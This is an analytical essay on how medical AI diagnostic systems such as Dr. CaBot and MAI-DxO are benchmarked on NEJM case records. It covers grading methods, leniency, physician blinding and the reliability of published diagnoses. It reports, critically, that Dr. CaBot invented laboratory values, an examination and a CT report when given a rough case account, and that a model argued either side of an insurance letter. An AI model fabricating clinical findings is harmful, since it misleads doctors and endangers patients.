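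The same journal published a separate letter by Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg that month, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* summarises. They argue that most published work measures how algorithms perform on old or tightly controlled data, and that research funding may reward novelty and high scores over studies of whether patients benefit. Case records are old, tightly controlled data, and a team can test an algorithm on hundreds of them in an afternoon, whereas a trial with patients takes years.

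The editorial is about medical AI in general, and AI may improve care even though evidence that it does is scarce. Still, the editorial weakens any argument that infers better care directly from a high NEJM score. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh who edits a journal alongside the o1-preview study's senior authors, also distinguishes diagnostic performance from better care. Harrison thinks these systems are starting to look like useful second-opinion tools, but wants studies showing that they help staff make better decisions, reduce harm and avoid unnecessary tests.

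### Second opinions on hard cases

Defenders of the cases reply that doctors need help when the usual explanations have failed, not with colds, and that those patients look much more like the ones in NEJM. The base-rate table supports this reply. If a doctor consults the system only after ruling out the common causes, the chance that the patient has the rare disease might have risen from one in 1,000 to one in 10, and two-thirds of the flags would be right instead of one in 56. The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate is still 5% among these more complicated patients, which somebody would have to measure.

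Buckley and colleagues tested Dr. CaBot on patients of this kind, using the referral letters of 72 people whose doctors had sent them to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for patients who remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. Dr. CaBot listed the specific disease or the responsible gene in 64% of the cases and ranked it first in 49%. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. Only 26 of the patients had been diagnosed through the network's own evaluation, and for the other 46 the "correct" answer was the network's leading hypothesis after a review of the records. Some of the letters also seem to have mentioned the diagnosis, since the researchers report separately on 26 cases in which the letter did not. In those, Dr. CaBot listed the disease or gene in eight and ranked it first in six.

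Eight in 26 is still a useful yield among patients whose doctors had run out of ideas, as long as a genetic test or a specialist can check the suggestions without much risk. The result also partly answers Dr Ng's objection, because these cases were still unsolved when the doctors wrote the letters.

Adam Rodman, a senior author of the o1-preview study, defends a similarly limited use. Rodman told JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, that the results on emergency patients show the model's diagnostic skill is not just an artefact of vignettes. Rodman compared the model's role to "a second set of eyes" and said that deploying it would not by itself change care.

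The reply is much weaker for systems used on every patient who comes in. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan to test MAI-DxO next on triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to the Reuters story. Many people in a waiting room have nothing seriously wrong with them, and a system validated only on NEJM cases will have an unknown false-alarm rate there.

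## The view that the reasoning should be judged as well as the answer

A discussant has to name a diagnosis, defend it in front of colleagues and then write up the argument for the journal. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) complain in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, an earlier version of the paper on Dr. CaBot, that most tests of AI ignore the argument and check only whether a program's list contains the published answer. They think the cases can also test how a system weighs evidence, which test it would order next and whether it can find the relevant literature. Manrai (2025) called the final diagnosis "only part of the story" in *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis*, a talk to hospital doctors.

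Two correct diagnoses can rest on different arguments, as happened at a public contest at Harvard in July 2025. *If AI Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors*, a New Yorker article by a physician, describes the event. The patient was a 41-year-old man with about ten days of fever, aches and swollen ankles, a painful rash on his shins, and nodules in his lungs. Daniel Restrepo, an internist at Massachusetts General and a co-author of the Dr. CaBot paper, picked out four findings that seemed to belong together, ruled out lymphoma because the illness had come on too fast, and settled on Löfgren syndrome, a rare form of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis. Dr. CaBot gave the same diagnosis but relied largely on the scan, where the nodules followed the lymphatic vessels of the lung. It also advised a lymph-node biopsy, which most experts consider unnecessary for this condition. Top-1 accuracy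 gives both answers full marks because it doesn't take the biopsy advice into account.

Another Harvard team, led by Arya Rao, has evidence that a good score on final diagnoses can hide a weakness elsewhere. According to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026), the team found that language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at producing a differential. The team's main measure covers five areas of clinical reasoning and treats a model's scores as the corners of a polygon, whose area is the overall result. If r₁ to r₅ are the five scores and the corners lie on evenly spaced spokes, the area as a share of its maximum is

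(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) ÷ 5

A model that scores 90% in every category gets an area of 81%. If one score drops to 50%, the average falls by 8 points, to 82%, but the area falls by 14, to 67%. The measure therefore penalises a single weak category more than an average would.

### How Dr. CaBot produces a discussion

Dr. CaBot runs on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. According to NEJM Clinician, a companion site to the journal, the system was trained on all the hospital's published case records, but Buckley and colleagues report that it looks up cases as it works.

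The system first converts the new case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It compares this with the embeddings of more than 6,000 earlier cases and picks the two whose presentations are most like the new one. By default, both date from 2000 or later and appeared within two years of the new case. A user can choose an earlier decade, such as the 1950s, and the system will imitate a discussant of that period.

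The model receives only the discussants' differentials from those two cases, with an instruction to copy their style. The differentials could also suggest candidate diagnoses, because a discussant who faced a similar patient probably considered some of the same diseases.

Next, Dr. CaBot can make up to 25 searches of about 1.6 million abstracts from 204 prominent clinical journals. The researchers exclude the case itself from the results. The search tool matters because models are bad at recalling references. When o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had to name the paper behind a clinical claim from memory, its ten suggestions included the right one 25% of the time. With a search tool, the figure rose to 47%, although fewer than half of the papers had an abstract it could search.

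The model then writes its differential as continuous prose. Its instructions discourage bullet points and tell it to omit any section headed "Conclusion", because published discussions don't have one. For the talk, o3 writes the slides and a script for each, and a second model reads the script aloud. The researchers told o3 to explain where the talk was going, as lecturers do, and to include an occasional "um". The video lasts about five minutes. Dr. CaBot had six minutes to prepare for the Harvard contest, compared with Restrepo's six weeks.

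### What CPC-Bench measures

CPC-Bench draws on all 7,102 case records published up to February 2025, along with 1,021 picture quizzes from NEJM's Image Challenge. It has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. In four tasks, the model gives a ranked list of diagnoses based on the full text, the images and tables alone, text that reveals the case in stages, or text that leaves out normal findings. Three are multiple-choice tests, one on the written presentation and two on images. In the other three, the model plans the next test, finds the paper that a discussant cited, and gives the evidence for and against each disease on its list.

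The benchmark is "physician-validated" in the sense that physicians checked samples of it. Ten physicians, half of them still in training, annotated 100 records in total, 20 each, with two physicians per record. They marked where each stage of the illness began and which findings were normal. The researchers used these annotations to develop and check a language-model method, which then annotated the other cases. A language model also wrote most of the multiple-choice questions. Two physicians checked 50 questions about the text and 50 about the images, and found one invalid question in each set.

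Buckley and colleagues found that the best models did much better with text than with images:

| Task | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in the top ten, from the full text | 84% | 78% |
| Appropriate next test | 98% | 92% |
| Multiple-choice questions on the presentation | 88% | 84% |
| Cited paper in the top ten, from memory | 32% | 49% |
| Image Challenge, all questions | 82% | 84% |
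| Image Challenge, picture with no description | 67% | 67% |
| Multiple-choice questions on case images | 72% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top ten, from images and tables alone | 40% | 40% |

On the first task, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of the 377 cases. Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet listed it in the top ten in 69% of cases, the freely downloadable Llama 3.1 in 58%, and the much older GPT-3.5 in 44%. None of these models had extra medical training for the test, and the researchers conclude that larger models and longer reasoning have improved performance more than medical fine-tuning or clever prompts.

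The 98% score for choosing the next test is less impressive than it looks because the grading is lenient. A plan gets full marks if it includes the tests that the doctors ordered, and there is no penalty for adding unnecessary ones. A different plan gets partial credit if it would have helped. The literature task is graded strictly, with credit only for the paper that the discussant cited, even if another supports the claim just as well.

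Accuracy on images also varies by specialty. On pictures with no description, o3 identified 76% of the skin conditions but only 55% of the radiology images. A discussant who misread that many scans would struggle with cases like the toothpick one, where the main clue was a strip of tissue between two organs.

Other researchers can submit models to a public leaderboard, which uses a private version of the questions. The scores above are for models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how well today's models would do.

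### Doctors who mistook the machine for the expert

To test the quality of the written discussions, five internal medicine physicians compared Dr. CaBot's differentials with those of the NEJM discussants without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 judgements, or 26%. (The earlier version of the paper counts 27 cases in this comparison and the later version 31.)

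The researchers conclude that physicians struggle to tell the machine's text from the human's, but the physicians did worse than they would have by guessing. Guessing would be right about half the time, or in 31 of the 62. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' accuracy runs from 17% to 38%, well below half. They apparently did see a difference but misinterpreted it, usually taking the machine's text for the human's. One of them called a human expert's discussion "crazy verbose and really hard to follow" and said it would be shocking if a physician had written it.

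The developers were partly aiming for this. They had given the system examples of the style, banned formatting that tends to identify text as written by a language model, and revised the system with feedback from physicians. They also left out cases in which the discussant had made figures or tables or used tools that the model lacked. Leaving out those cases keeps the comparison blind and arguably fair, but it also excludes some of what a good discussant does.

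For 22 of the cases, physicians also rated the differentials from 1 to 5 on overall quality, justification of the diagnosis, citations and how well they would engage a learner. Dr. CaBot scored higher than the published discussants on all four scales, none of which measures whether the diagnosis was correct. The raters were all internists, but many of the cases require specialist knowledge, and Buckley and colleagues want specialists to take part in future. A rheumatologist might object to an argument about a rare rheumatic disease that a general internist finds convincing.

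### An AI discussion in print

NEJM published its first AI-generated diagnosis for the toothpick case, so readers could compare it with Dhaliwal's themselves. According to NEJM Clinician, Dhaliwal and Dr. CaBot had worked independently from the same presentation and initial imaging. The editors printed the AI's text word for word and warned, in a note that Caruso quotes, that nobody had analysed it for correctness and that any factual errors remained.

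Accounts differ on whether Dr. CaBot solved the case. Caruso, writing for Harvard Medical School, reports that it reached a "comparable final diagnosis" by a different route. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2025) says that Dhaliwal was correct and Dr. CaBot was not. Harvard built Dr. CaBot and Dhaliwal works at UCSF, so each account favors its own institution. Both accounts could be fair if Dr. CaBot identified some of the illness, such as the infection or the damage to the gut, but not the toothpick. A single right-or-wrong mark could not record such a partly correct answer. Because Dhaliwal's and Dr. CaBot's reasoning were both published, readers can find where they diverged and decide how much the difference matters.

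### Patients without a published answer

Dr. CaBot's results on the 72 referral letters from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network depend heavily on whether the letter mentioned the diagnosis. The last row of the table comes from subtracting the second from the first:

| Referral letters | Patients | Disease or gene on the list | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 46 (64%) | 35 (49%) |
| Diagnosis not mentioned | 26 | 8 (31%) | 6 (23%) |
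| Remainder | 46 | 38 (83%) | 29 (63%) |

When the referring doctor had already written down the right disease, perhaps as one suspicion among several, the system only had to recognise it. Recognising it is useful if the doctor had failed to follow it up, but it is much easier than thinking of the disease. The 31% is the better estimate of how often Dr. CaBot contributes a new idea, but with only 26 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

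For the 46 patients whose reference answer was only the network's leading hypothesis (not necessarily the same 46 as in the table's last row), a match means Dr. CaBot agreed with the network's experts. If the experts were wrong and Dr. CaBot was right, its answer did not count as a match.

A better test would follow patients until someone confirmed or ruled out what the system suggested. A later study of another model moved in that direction. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reports that the model helped some people reach a diagnosis after years of unexplained illness.

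### Who marks an argument?

No test can settle whether an argument was good in the way that a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, even when every doctor got it wrong. Researchers who grade the reasoning therefore have to rely on expert opinion, which brings back the problems that confirmed diagnoses were supposed to avoid.

CPC-Bench's reasoning task is a clear example. It breaks the discussant's argument into points, each made up of a disease, a piece of evidence, and whether the evidence counts for or against the disease. It does the same with the model's answer, and another language model looks for matches:

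recall = matching points ÷ all the discussant's points

precision = matching points ÷ all the model's points

If the discussant makes 20 points and the model makes 25, 10 of which match, recall is 50% and precision is 40%. The model's other 15 points lower its precision whether they are good or bad. If Restrepo's talk had been the answer key at the Harvard contest, Dr. CaBot would have lost precision for any finding on the scan that it mentioned and he did not, even though they agreed on the diagnosis.

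A discussant can also be wrong. Buckley and colleagues compared discussants' conclusions with the final diagnoses in 5,673 cases and found that the discussants were right in 62% of cases in the 1940s and 86% in the 2000s and 2010s. If a model is graded on how well its reasoning matches the discussant's, it cannot outscore the discussant, and in about one recent case in seven it can earn marks for repeating reasoning that led to the wrong diagnosis.

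Asking physicians to rate the whole discussion avoids this ceiling because they can prefer the machine's argument, and they did. But they may also rate a well-written discussion higher than its medical reasoning deserves. Manrai's own group has shown how easily a language model can argue either side. When they had a model write to an insurer as a specialist on behalf of a 14-year-old boy who was short for his age, it strongly recommended growth hormone. When they asked it to review the letter as the insurer, it refused the treatment because the evidence did not show a clear medical need.

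The New Yorker's writer found a more alarming problem after getting access to Dr. CaBot. The writer typed in a rough account of a real patient, a cyclist whose large intestine had twisted, without organizing it as a doctor would. The system produced one of its usual polished talks, but it invented laboratory values, a physical examination and a CT report, and diagnosed a twisted stomach. Anyone who saw only the slides could easily have rated them highly. When the writer entered a proper medical summary, Dr. CaBot did not appear to make anything up. It wrongly placed the blockage in the small intestine, but correctly advised calling the surgeons early.

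Persuasive writing can make a system less useful even if its accuracy stays the same. For example, a system might be right in 60 cases out of 100. If its arguments are clear enough for a doctor to catch 30 of the 40 mistakes, the doctor accepts 70 answers, and 86% of them are right. If smoother arguments lead the doctor to catch only 10 mistakes, the doctor accepts 90 answers, and 67% of them are right. Readers might well rate the smoother arguments higher.

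The cyclist's case is also a good reason to look at the reasoning, because a score for the final diagnosis would have counted the first attempt as an ordinary miss and left out the invented scan. A marker can check for invention without judging style, by looking up whether each finding appears in the record and whether a cited paper exists and supports the claim. The marker can also check whether the proposed test was the one that settled the case. These checks keep much of the independence that makes confirmed cases attractive, and they would support the Harvard group's position better than ratings of overall quality.

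Even an argument that passes all these checks may not show how the model reached its answer, because a model can settle on a disease for one reason and give a different, plausible reason in its written differential. People do this too, and the human discussions in NEJM are written up after the live talk. *Critique of impure reason*, a review in *eLife*, finds surprisingly few studies of how medical language models reason and calls such work more important than overall accuracy. A sound argument is useful for teaching even if the model reached its answer another way, but a doctor who wants to know when to trust the model needs the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the answer.

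Dhaliwal makes a different objection, that asking AI to solve a case at all means "starting with the end". In the New Yorker article, he says he would rather it helped with what he calls wayfinding, by pointing out a trend in the patient's course, suggesting a useful blood test or finding a forgotten result. CPC-Bench's tasks on testing and literature come closer to this than a ranked list of diagnoses does. But they still start from a presentation that other doctors have organized, and much of the help Dhaliwal wants would come before anyone had written it.

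## How often the final diagnosis in a case record is right

Published cases can serve as an independent standard only if the published diagnoses are nearly always right. Researchers who grade the reasoning also need correct diagnoses to tell whether it led to the right disease. The direct check would be to have other pathologists re-read the slides from a sample of records, and to find out what happened to the patients in later years. Without such a check, the best evidence comes from studies of autopsies and biopsies in other hospitals, which suggest that the main disease is wrong in roughly 2% to 5% of records and that mistakes about the exact subtype or cause are more common.

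### What each kind of test can prove

An autopsy is the most thorough test, because the pathologist can examine every organ, including ones that nobody suspected. A clot in the lung artery or a tumour in the pancreas is hard to dispute once it has been found. Autopsies are weaker when the cause of death leaves no visible mark, as may happen with a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002) collected figures on how often doubt remained after an autopsy: 0.4% of autopsies at a Danish hospital in 1974, about 5% in a 1993 survey of 248 American pathology departments, 25% after heart surgery at Johns Hopkins, and 46% of fetal deaths at the University of Colorado.

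*Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, a review published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that 1% to 5% of cases usually remain unresolved after a technically adequate autopsy. It also reports that only one small study had examined error or disagreement in interpreting autopsies, which is surprising for a test that doctors treat as definitive.

A biopsy samples a small piece of tissue, usually from a living patient. If the piece contains lymphoma, the patient almost certainly has lymphoma, but the needle can miss the diseased tissue. In *CT-Guided Transthoracic Biopsy of Pulmonary Lesions*, 33 of 183 lung biopsies gave no diagnosis, and 22 of those 33 patients had cancer. Thirteen of the 33 samples had shown only harmless-looking features such as scar tissue, and five of those 13 came from cancers. The final diagnosis in a case record is therefore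 much more likely to be right if a biopsy found the disease than if doctors reached the diagnosis by using a biopsy to rule out another disease.

A positive culture proves that a living microbe was in the sample, but the microbe may be a contaminant from the skin. A culture can also miss the microbe causing the illness if earlier antibiotics stop it from growing. The source of the sample matters too. Finding *Streptococcus anginosus* in the toothpick patient's blood was strong evidence of infection because blood should be free of bacteria, but finding it in a throat swab would have meant little.

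Genetic tests can show almost beyond doubt that a patient carries a particular variant, but showing that the variant caused the illness is harder. Laboratories often find variants whose effect nobody knows, and some people carry a harmful variant all their lives without falling ill.

Serology, the search for antibodies in the blood, can show that the immune system has responded to something. The response may be to an old infection or a related microbe, and a sample from the first days of an illness may contain no antibodies yet. In the hantavirus case, a molecular test for the virus itself supported the antibody result and removed most of that doubt. Skin tests, which also depend on an immune response, can miss even a severe infection. Niebyl's Yale medical thesis, *An analysis of diagnostic reasoning in clinico-pathological conferences* (1967), describes a discussant who ruled out tuberculosis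 because repeated skin tests were negative. The patient had tuberculosis in the lungs, intestines, liver and spleen.

Scans show the location and shape of an abnormality, but often not what it is made of. *Clinical and FDG-PET/CT Suspicion of Malignant Disease* reports on 88 biopsies from patients whose scans had suggested cancer. Pathologists found cancer in 83, so the scans were usually right that cancer was present, but they were less reliable about which cancer it was. A 77-year-old man's suspected lung cancer was a lymphoma, and a 69-year-old woman's suspected lung cancer had spread from the colon.

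Improvement on treatment is the weakest confirmation of a diagnosis. Steroids can shrink the swellings of sarcoidosis, IgG4-related disease and some lymphomas, and many infections clear up without treatment. The toothpick patient's recovery on antibiotics is consistent with both aspiration pneumonia and lung damage from the sepsis.

### Which tests settled the published cases

Niebyl went through the conferences that the hospital published in 1922, 1942 and 1962, and noted whether an autopsy or surgical tissue supplied the answer:

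| Year | Cases | Autopsy | Surgical tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 154 | 150 (97%) | 4 (3%) |
| 1942 | 105 | 50 (48%) | 55 (52%) |
| 1962 | 86 | 35 (41%) | 51 (59%) |

The table slightly undercounts autopsies. If a patient died during or after surgery and the discussant didn't know about the death, Niebyl put the case in the surgical group even when a full autopsy followed.

The evidence for later decades is less complete. Among 2,525 records published from 1965 to 2020, about 7% had no section giving an anatomical or pathological diagnosis and ended with a clinical or expert's diagnosis. According to the prompt in *NEJM Reasoning Subset test*, a set of cases posted online for testing language models, confirmation sometimes comes from "clinical criteria or expert opinion". Not all of the other 93% are tissue diagnoses, because hospital pathology departments also run cultures and blood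 tests.

Three records from 2025 give some idea of how diagnoses in the series are now confirmed. The diagnosis in the toothpick case was based on an endoscopy and a culture, and the diagnosis in the hantavirus case was based on antibody and molecular tests. Case 18, which MAI-DxO attempted on the day of publication, required a biopsy with protein stains. These cases became well known because AI researchers and journalists used them, so they can't be used to estimate percentages. They do suggest that the old division between autopsy and surgical tissue would no longer describe the series.

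Benchmarks tend to treat all of these answers alike. Buckley and colleagues, for example, take the final diagnosis from the last section of the record whose heading contains the word "diagnosis". Under this rule, a diagnosis based on clinical judgement counts the same as one confirmed by autopsy. It would help if benchmarks recorded how each answer was confirmed, so that researchers could report separate scores for the best-proved cases.

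Buckley and colleagues made a similar comparison among their patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13 of the 26 patients whom the network had diagnosed through its own evaluation (50%), and for 33 of the 46 who had only a leading hypothesis (72%). With so few patients, the gap could be due to chance or to a difference in the referral letters. But one would also expect such a gap if a model trained on doctors' writing is more likely to match doctors' guesses than proven diagnoses.

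### What autopsies reveal about diagnoses made in life

Because autopsies are thorough, researchers have used them to find out how often doctors had misdiagnosed the patient. They usually classify what they find with a scheme named after Lee Goldman, which *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* describes. A class I error is a missed major diagnosis that would have changed treatment and might have affected survival. A class II error is a missed major diagnosis that would not have changed treatment or survival.

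In *The value of the autopsy in three medical eras* (1983), Goldman and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly chosen autopsies from each of three academic years at one Boston teaching hospital. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* covers 1,800 patients in East and West Berlin between 1988 and 2008, and *Comparison of Clinical Diagnoses and Autopsy Findings* covers 334 patients at a Miami hospital.

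| Place and date | Class I errors | All major errors (classes I and II) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1960 | 8% | 22% |
| Boston, 1970 | 12% | 23% |
| Boston, 1980 | 11% | 21% |
| Berlin, 2008 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Miami, 2009–2014 | 9.9% | not given |

Ultrasound and CT scanning came into use between the first and last Boston samples, but the error rate hardly changed. Goldman and colleagues found that doctors sometimes missed a major diagnosis because they relied too heavily on the new scans.

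Diagnosis may have improved even though the figures are flat. As hospitals perform fewer autopsies, they tend to reserve them for puzzling deaths, which raises the share that reveal errors. After adjusting for this and for differences between hospitals, Shojania and colleagues estimated that major errors fell by 28% per decade relative to the 1980 level. They expected autopsies at an American hospital in 2000 to reveal a major error in 8% to 23% of cases, depending on the share of deaths it autopsied. Their 2003 meta-analysis of 53 sets of autopsies, which *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* summarises, found a median major error rate of 23.5%, with a range from 4.1% to 49.8%.

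Doctors' confidence was only a partial guide to whether their diagnoses were right. At Leiden University Hospital in 1984, clinicians made major errors in 4% of the cases they called certain, 15% of those they called probable and 46% of those they called uncertain. In a larger Scottish study, however, autopsies failed to confirm a quarter of the diagnoses that clinicians considered certain.

These error rates don't apply to NEJM's answers, because most of the diagnoses that the autopsies overturned had never been confirmed by a decisive test, and people who die in hospital are harder to diagnose than those who go home. Many of the errors were also omissions. For example, a patient with proven lymphoma may die of an unsuspected clot in the lung, in which case the lymphoma diagnosis is correct but incomplete. In *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings*, a study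 of intensive care patients, autopsies contradicted or added to the clinical diagnosis in 23.1% of cases, but only 10.1% involved the cause of death and 2.3% were class I errors.

The figures do apply to records that rest on clinical judgement alone. If 7% of records are like this and a quarter of those are wrong, they account for just under two wrong answers per 100 records overall. The remaining errors must come from tests that doctors regarded as decisive.

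### When pathologists disagree about a slide

A biopsy result looks like a fact by the time it reaches a case record, but it began as one specialist's reading of a stained slice of tissue. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, measured how far such readings differ. They assembled 240 breast biopsies, one slide each, and had three internationally known experts agree on a diagnosis for every slide. Then 115 practising pathologists read 60 slides apiece, which produced 6,900 readings. Overall, 75.3% agreed with the panel, but agreement depended heavily on the disease:

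| Panel's diagnosis | Practising pathologists who agreed | Panel members' own first readings that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal growth pattern | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal growth, not cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

The row for invasive cancer is the most reassuring for users of case records, which more often concern advanced disease than borderline growths. The 75.3% figure is also lower than it would be in a clinic, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many borderline slides. Their pathologists worked from a single slide per case and knew only the woman's age and the type of biopsy.

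The panel could also be wrong. All three experts gave the same first answer for 180 of the 240 slides and settled the other 60 by discussion. For 17 of those 60, their final diagnosis differed from the one practising pathologists chose most often. The experts may well have been right about all 17, but no further test could confirm it. The same difficulty arises when an adjudicator settles a dispute over a chest X-ray.

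Pathologists sometimes change their diagnosis when they see the same slide again. According to figures quoted in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread their own breast slides after six months repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases with atypia. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology*, a meta-analysis, found much higher agreement between readings from a glass slide and from a digital image. They matched in 98.3% of cases if clinically unimportant differences were ignored, and in 92% if they were counted. But the same pathologist made both readings in 23 of its 25 studies, so it mainly shows that switching between glass and digital seldom changes a pathologist's diagnosis.

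Breast biopsies are only a limited guide to a series with many cases of lymphoma, infection and inflamed blood vessels. *The surgical pathology laboratory in Mwanza, Tanzania* covers a wider range of tissue, including 29 lymphoid disorders. On review, 27 of the 29 (93%) kept their broad category, such as malignant or benign, but only 22 (76%) kept their exact subtype. The sample is very small, and the laboratory had not been working independently for long. Still, the drop is consistent with the breast results. Pathologists agree much more often on whether a serious disease is present than on its exact form.

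*Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease Associated With Seronegative Erosive Chronic Polyarthritis*, by Lo, Kane and colleagues, describes a patient whose lymph node first appeared to contain diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. After a detailed review with extra protein stains, the doctors changed the diagnosis to Castleman disease, a disorder in which lymph nodes enlarge. If they had stopped at the first report, the case record would have contained a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis of the wrong disease.

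### Finding a disease and finding the cause

Even a correct reading may not explain why the patient fell ill. Many old men die with a small prostate cancer that never caused symptoms, so a pathologist who finds one has not necessarily found the cause of a fever. Similarly, if the doctors in the toothpick case had stopped at the blood culture, they could have correctly recorded a *Streptococcus anginosus* infection and missed the toothpick.

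Different diseases can also look alike in tissue. *Muscle biopsy in genomic era* compares muscle biopsy conclusions with the diagnosis on record at each patient's last follow-up. The two agreed in 47 of 50 cases of inflammatory muscle disease (94%). They agreed less often where the biopsy suggested a fault in the cells' energy supply (26 of 35, or 74%) or a congenital or vacuolar disorder (19 of 28, or 68%). The true agreement may be lower, since the biopsy probably influenced the final diagnosis. The comparison also leaves out nearly half of the 401 patients because the hospital had no conclusive diagnosis on file for them.

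A benchmark for diagnosing muscle diseases would contain these errors if its answers relied on the biopsy alone. The risk is smaller when the record also includes a genetic result that fits both the biopsy findings and the patient's symptoms.

### Diseases that have changed names, and diseases that leave no trace

A diagnosis can be right when it is published and wrong by later standards. Benjamin Castleman first described Castleman disease in a 1954 case record in the series. Before then, no discussant could have named it, and a pathologist looking at the same slide would have had to give a different diagnosis.

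In earlier decades, the 2025 cases would also have received diagnoses that are now out of date. Doctors first recognised the hantavirus lung disease in 1993, so an earlier record of a similar patient might have ended with a diagnosis of severe lung injury of unknown cause. They recognised IgG4-related disease as a single condition only in the early 2000s. Erdheim-Chester disease was known much earlier, but specialists reclassified it as a cancer after finding that its cells often share particular mutations.

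Niebyl gives an example of an old name that covers several modern diseases. A patient with a thyroid lump and rapidly worsening breathlessness turned out to have "idiopathic interstitial fibrosis of the lungs or Hamman-Rich syndrome". Doctors now separate the sudden form from slower kinds of lung scarring, which have different outlooks. A program that gave the modern name could be marked wrong even though its answer was more precise than the record.

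This matters most to researchers who compare performance across the whole century. Buckley and colleagues draw CPC-Bench's main diagnostic questions from cases published since January 2015, and the cases Nori and colleagues use in SDBench start in 2017. Few of the answers in either should therefore be out of date. But a model may have learned from older records and may repeat their outdated categories.

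Illnesses that no test can confirm hardly appear in the case records. Niebyl found a visible lesion in 148 of the 154 cases from 1922, 104 of 105 from 1942 and 84 of 86 from 1962, and considered the lack of other cases the main bias of the conferences as a way to study diagnosis. Migraine, irritable bowel syndrome and most psychiatric illness leave no lesion for a pathologist to find. Their absence helps to keep the published answers reliable, but that reliability can't extend to diagnoses doctors make without a lesion or a decisive test.

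### Mistakes that nobody corrects

According to Massachusetts General Hospital, the confirmed answer comes from a member of the hospital's pathology service. The conference compares the discussant's diagnosis with that answer, which exposes the discussant's mistakes, but it does not expose the pathologist's mistakes because nobody is assigned to check the pathologist afterwards.

The number of published corrections would be a poor estimate of how often the final diagnosis is wrong. Readers can object in letters to the journal, and editors can print a correction, but someone first has to suspect a mistake. The most useful evidence, how the patient's illness later develops, reaches the treating doctors rather than the readers. Clinicians found the errors in Microsoft's hospital-chart answers only by deliberately re-examining them, and checking case records would require the same kind of review.

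A benchmark may also miss later corrections, because researchers copy the text and answers at one point in time. If the journal then revises a diagnosis, the benchmark will keep penalizing the better answer until someone updates the copy.

### Why several tests are better than one

Most of the studies of error concern a single slide or an unproven diagnosis. The final diagnosis in a case record usually rests on more evidence. In the toothpick case, a scan, a culture and an endoscopy all pointed to the same gut injury. For all three to be wrong, several people using different equipment would have had to make mistakes that happened to agree.

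A pathologist who misreads 5% of slides and a laboratory test that is wrong in 5% of patients will both be wrong in only one patient in 400 if their mistakes are independent. Even then, they will seldom indicate the same wrong disease. When the two results disagree, the doctors have a reason to look again, as Lo and colleagues did.

The gain from a second test is smaller if one result influences the other, as may happen when the pathologist knows what the clinicians suspect. If half of the misread slides lead the second test to the same error, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times the rate for independent tests.

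There is good evidence that the pathologists were not simply repeating the discussants' opinions. By Niebyl's count, the final diagnosis contradicted all of the discussant's main diagnoses in 43 of 105 cases in 1942 and in 27 of 86 in 1962. The final diagnosis also does not depend on the doctors who later attempt the case in an AI study.

A reasonable guess is that 2% to 5% of records name the wrong main disease. Errors in clinical judgement alone could account for nearly 2 percentage points, and misread tissue or a finding that didn't cause the illness could add between a fraction of a point and about 3 points. If a mark depends on the exact subtype or the complete chain of causes, the share of records that are wrong could plausibly be 10%.

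### Which differences between systems the errors could hide

If label errors are independent of the systems' mistakes, every system loses about the same proportion of its score, so their ranking stays the same. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a true 10-point gap between two systems is measured as 9.5 points.

Label errors can change the ranking when one system repeats them and another doesn't. If system A repeats the published mistake in a mislabelled case and system B gives the true diagnosis, A is wrongly scored as correct and B as incorrect, which shifts the difference between their scores by two cases. In the worst case, a measured lead is reliable only if it is more than twice the label error rate. That means more than 4 percentage points at a 2% error rate and more than 10 at 5%.

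Nori and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of SDBench's cases without help, against 79.9% for MAI-DxO in a cheaper setting and 85.5% in its most accurate one. Their physicians averaged 20%. The table sets these leads beside the top-ten results from CPC-Bench:

| Comparison | Measured lead | Label error that could cancel it, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO (cheaper setting) over o3 alone | 1.3 points | about 0.7% |
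| o3 over Gemini 2.5 Pro, CPC-Bench | 6 points | 3% |
| MAI-DxO (most accurate setting) over o3 alone | 6.9 points | about 3.5% |
| o3 over Claude 4.0 Sonnet, CPC-Bench | 15 points | 7.5% |
| MAI-DxO (cheaper setting) over physicians | about 60 points | about 30% |

The smallest lead is four cases out of 304, and three wrong answers in the key could reverse it. That barely weakens Microsoft's argument for the cheaper setting, which is that it matches o3 while spending $2,397 per case on visits and tests instead of $7,850. A 5% error rate in the key could cancel the leads of 6 or 7 points. No plausible error rate could explain the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians, but the choice of physicians and the rules they worked under might.

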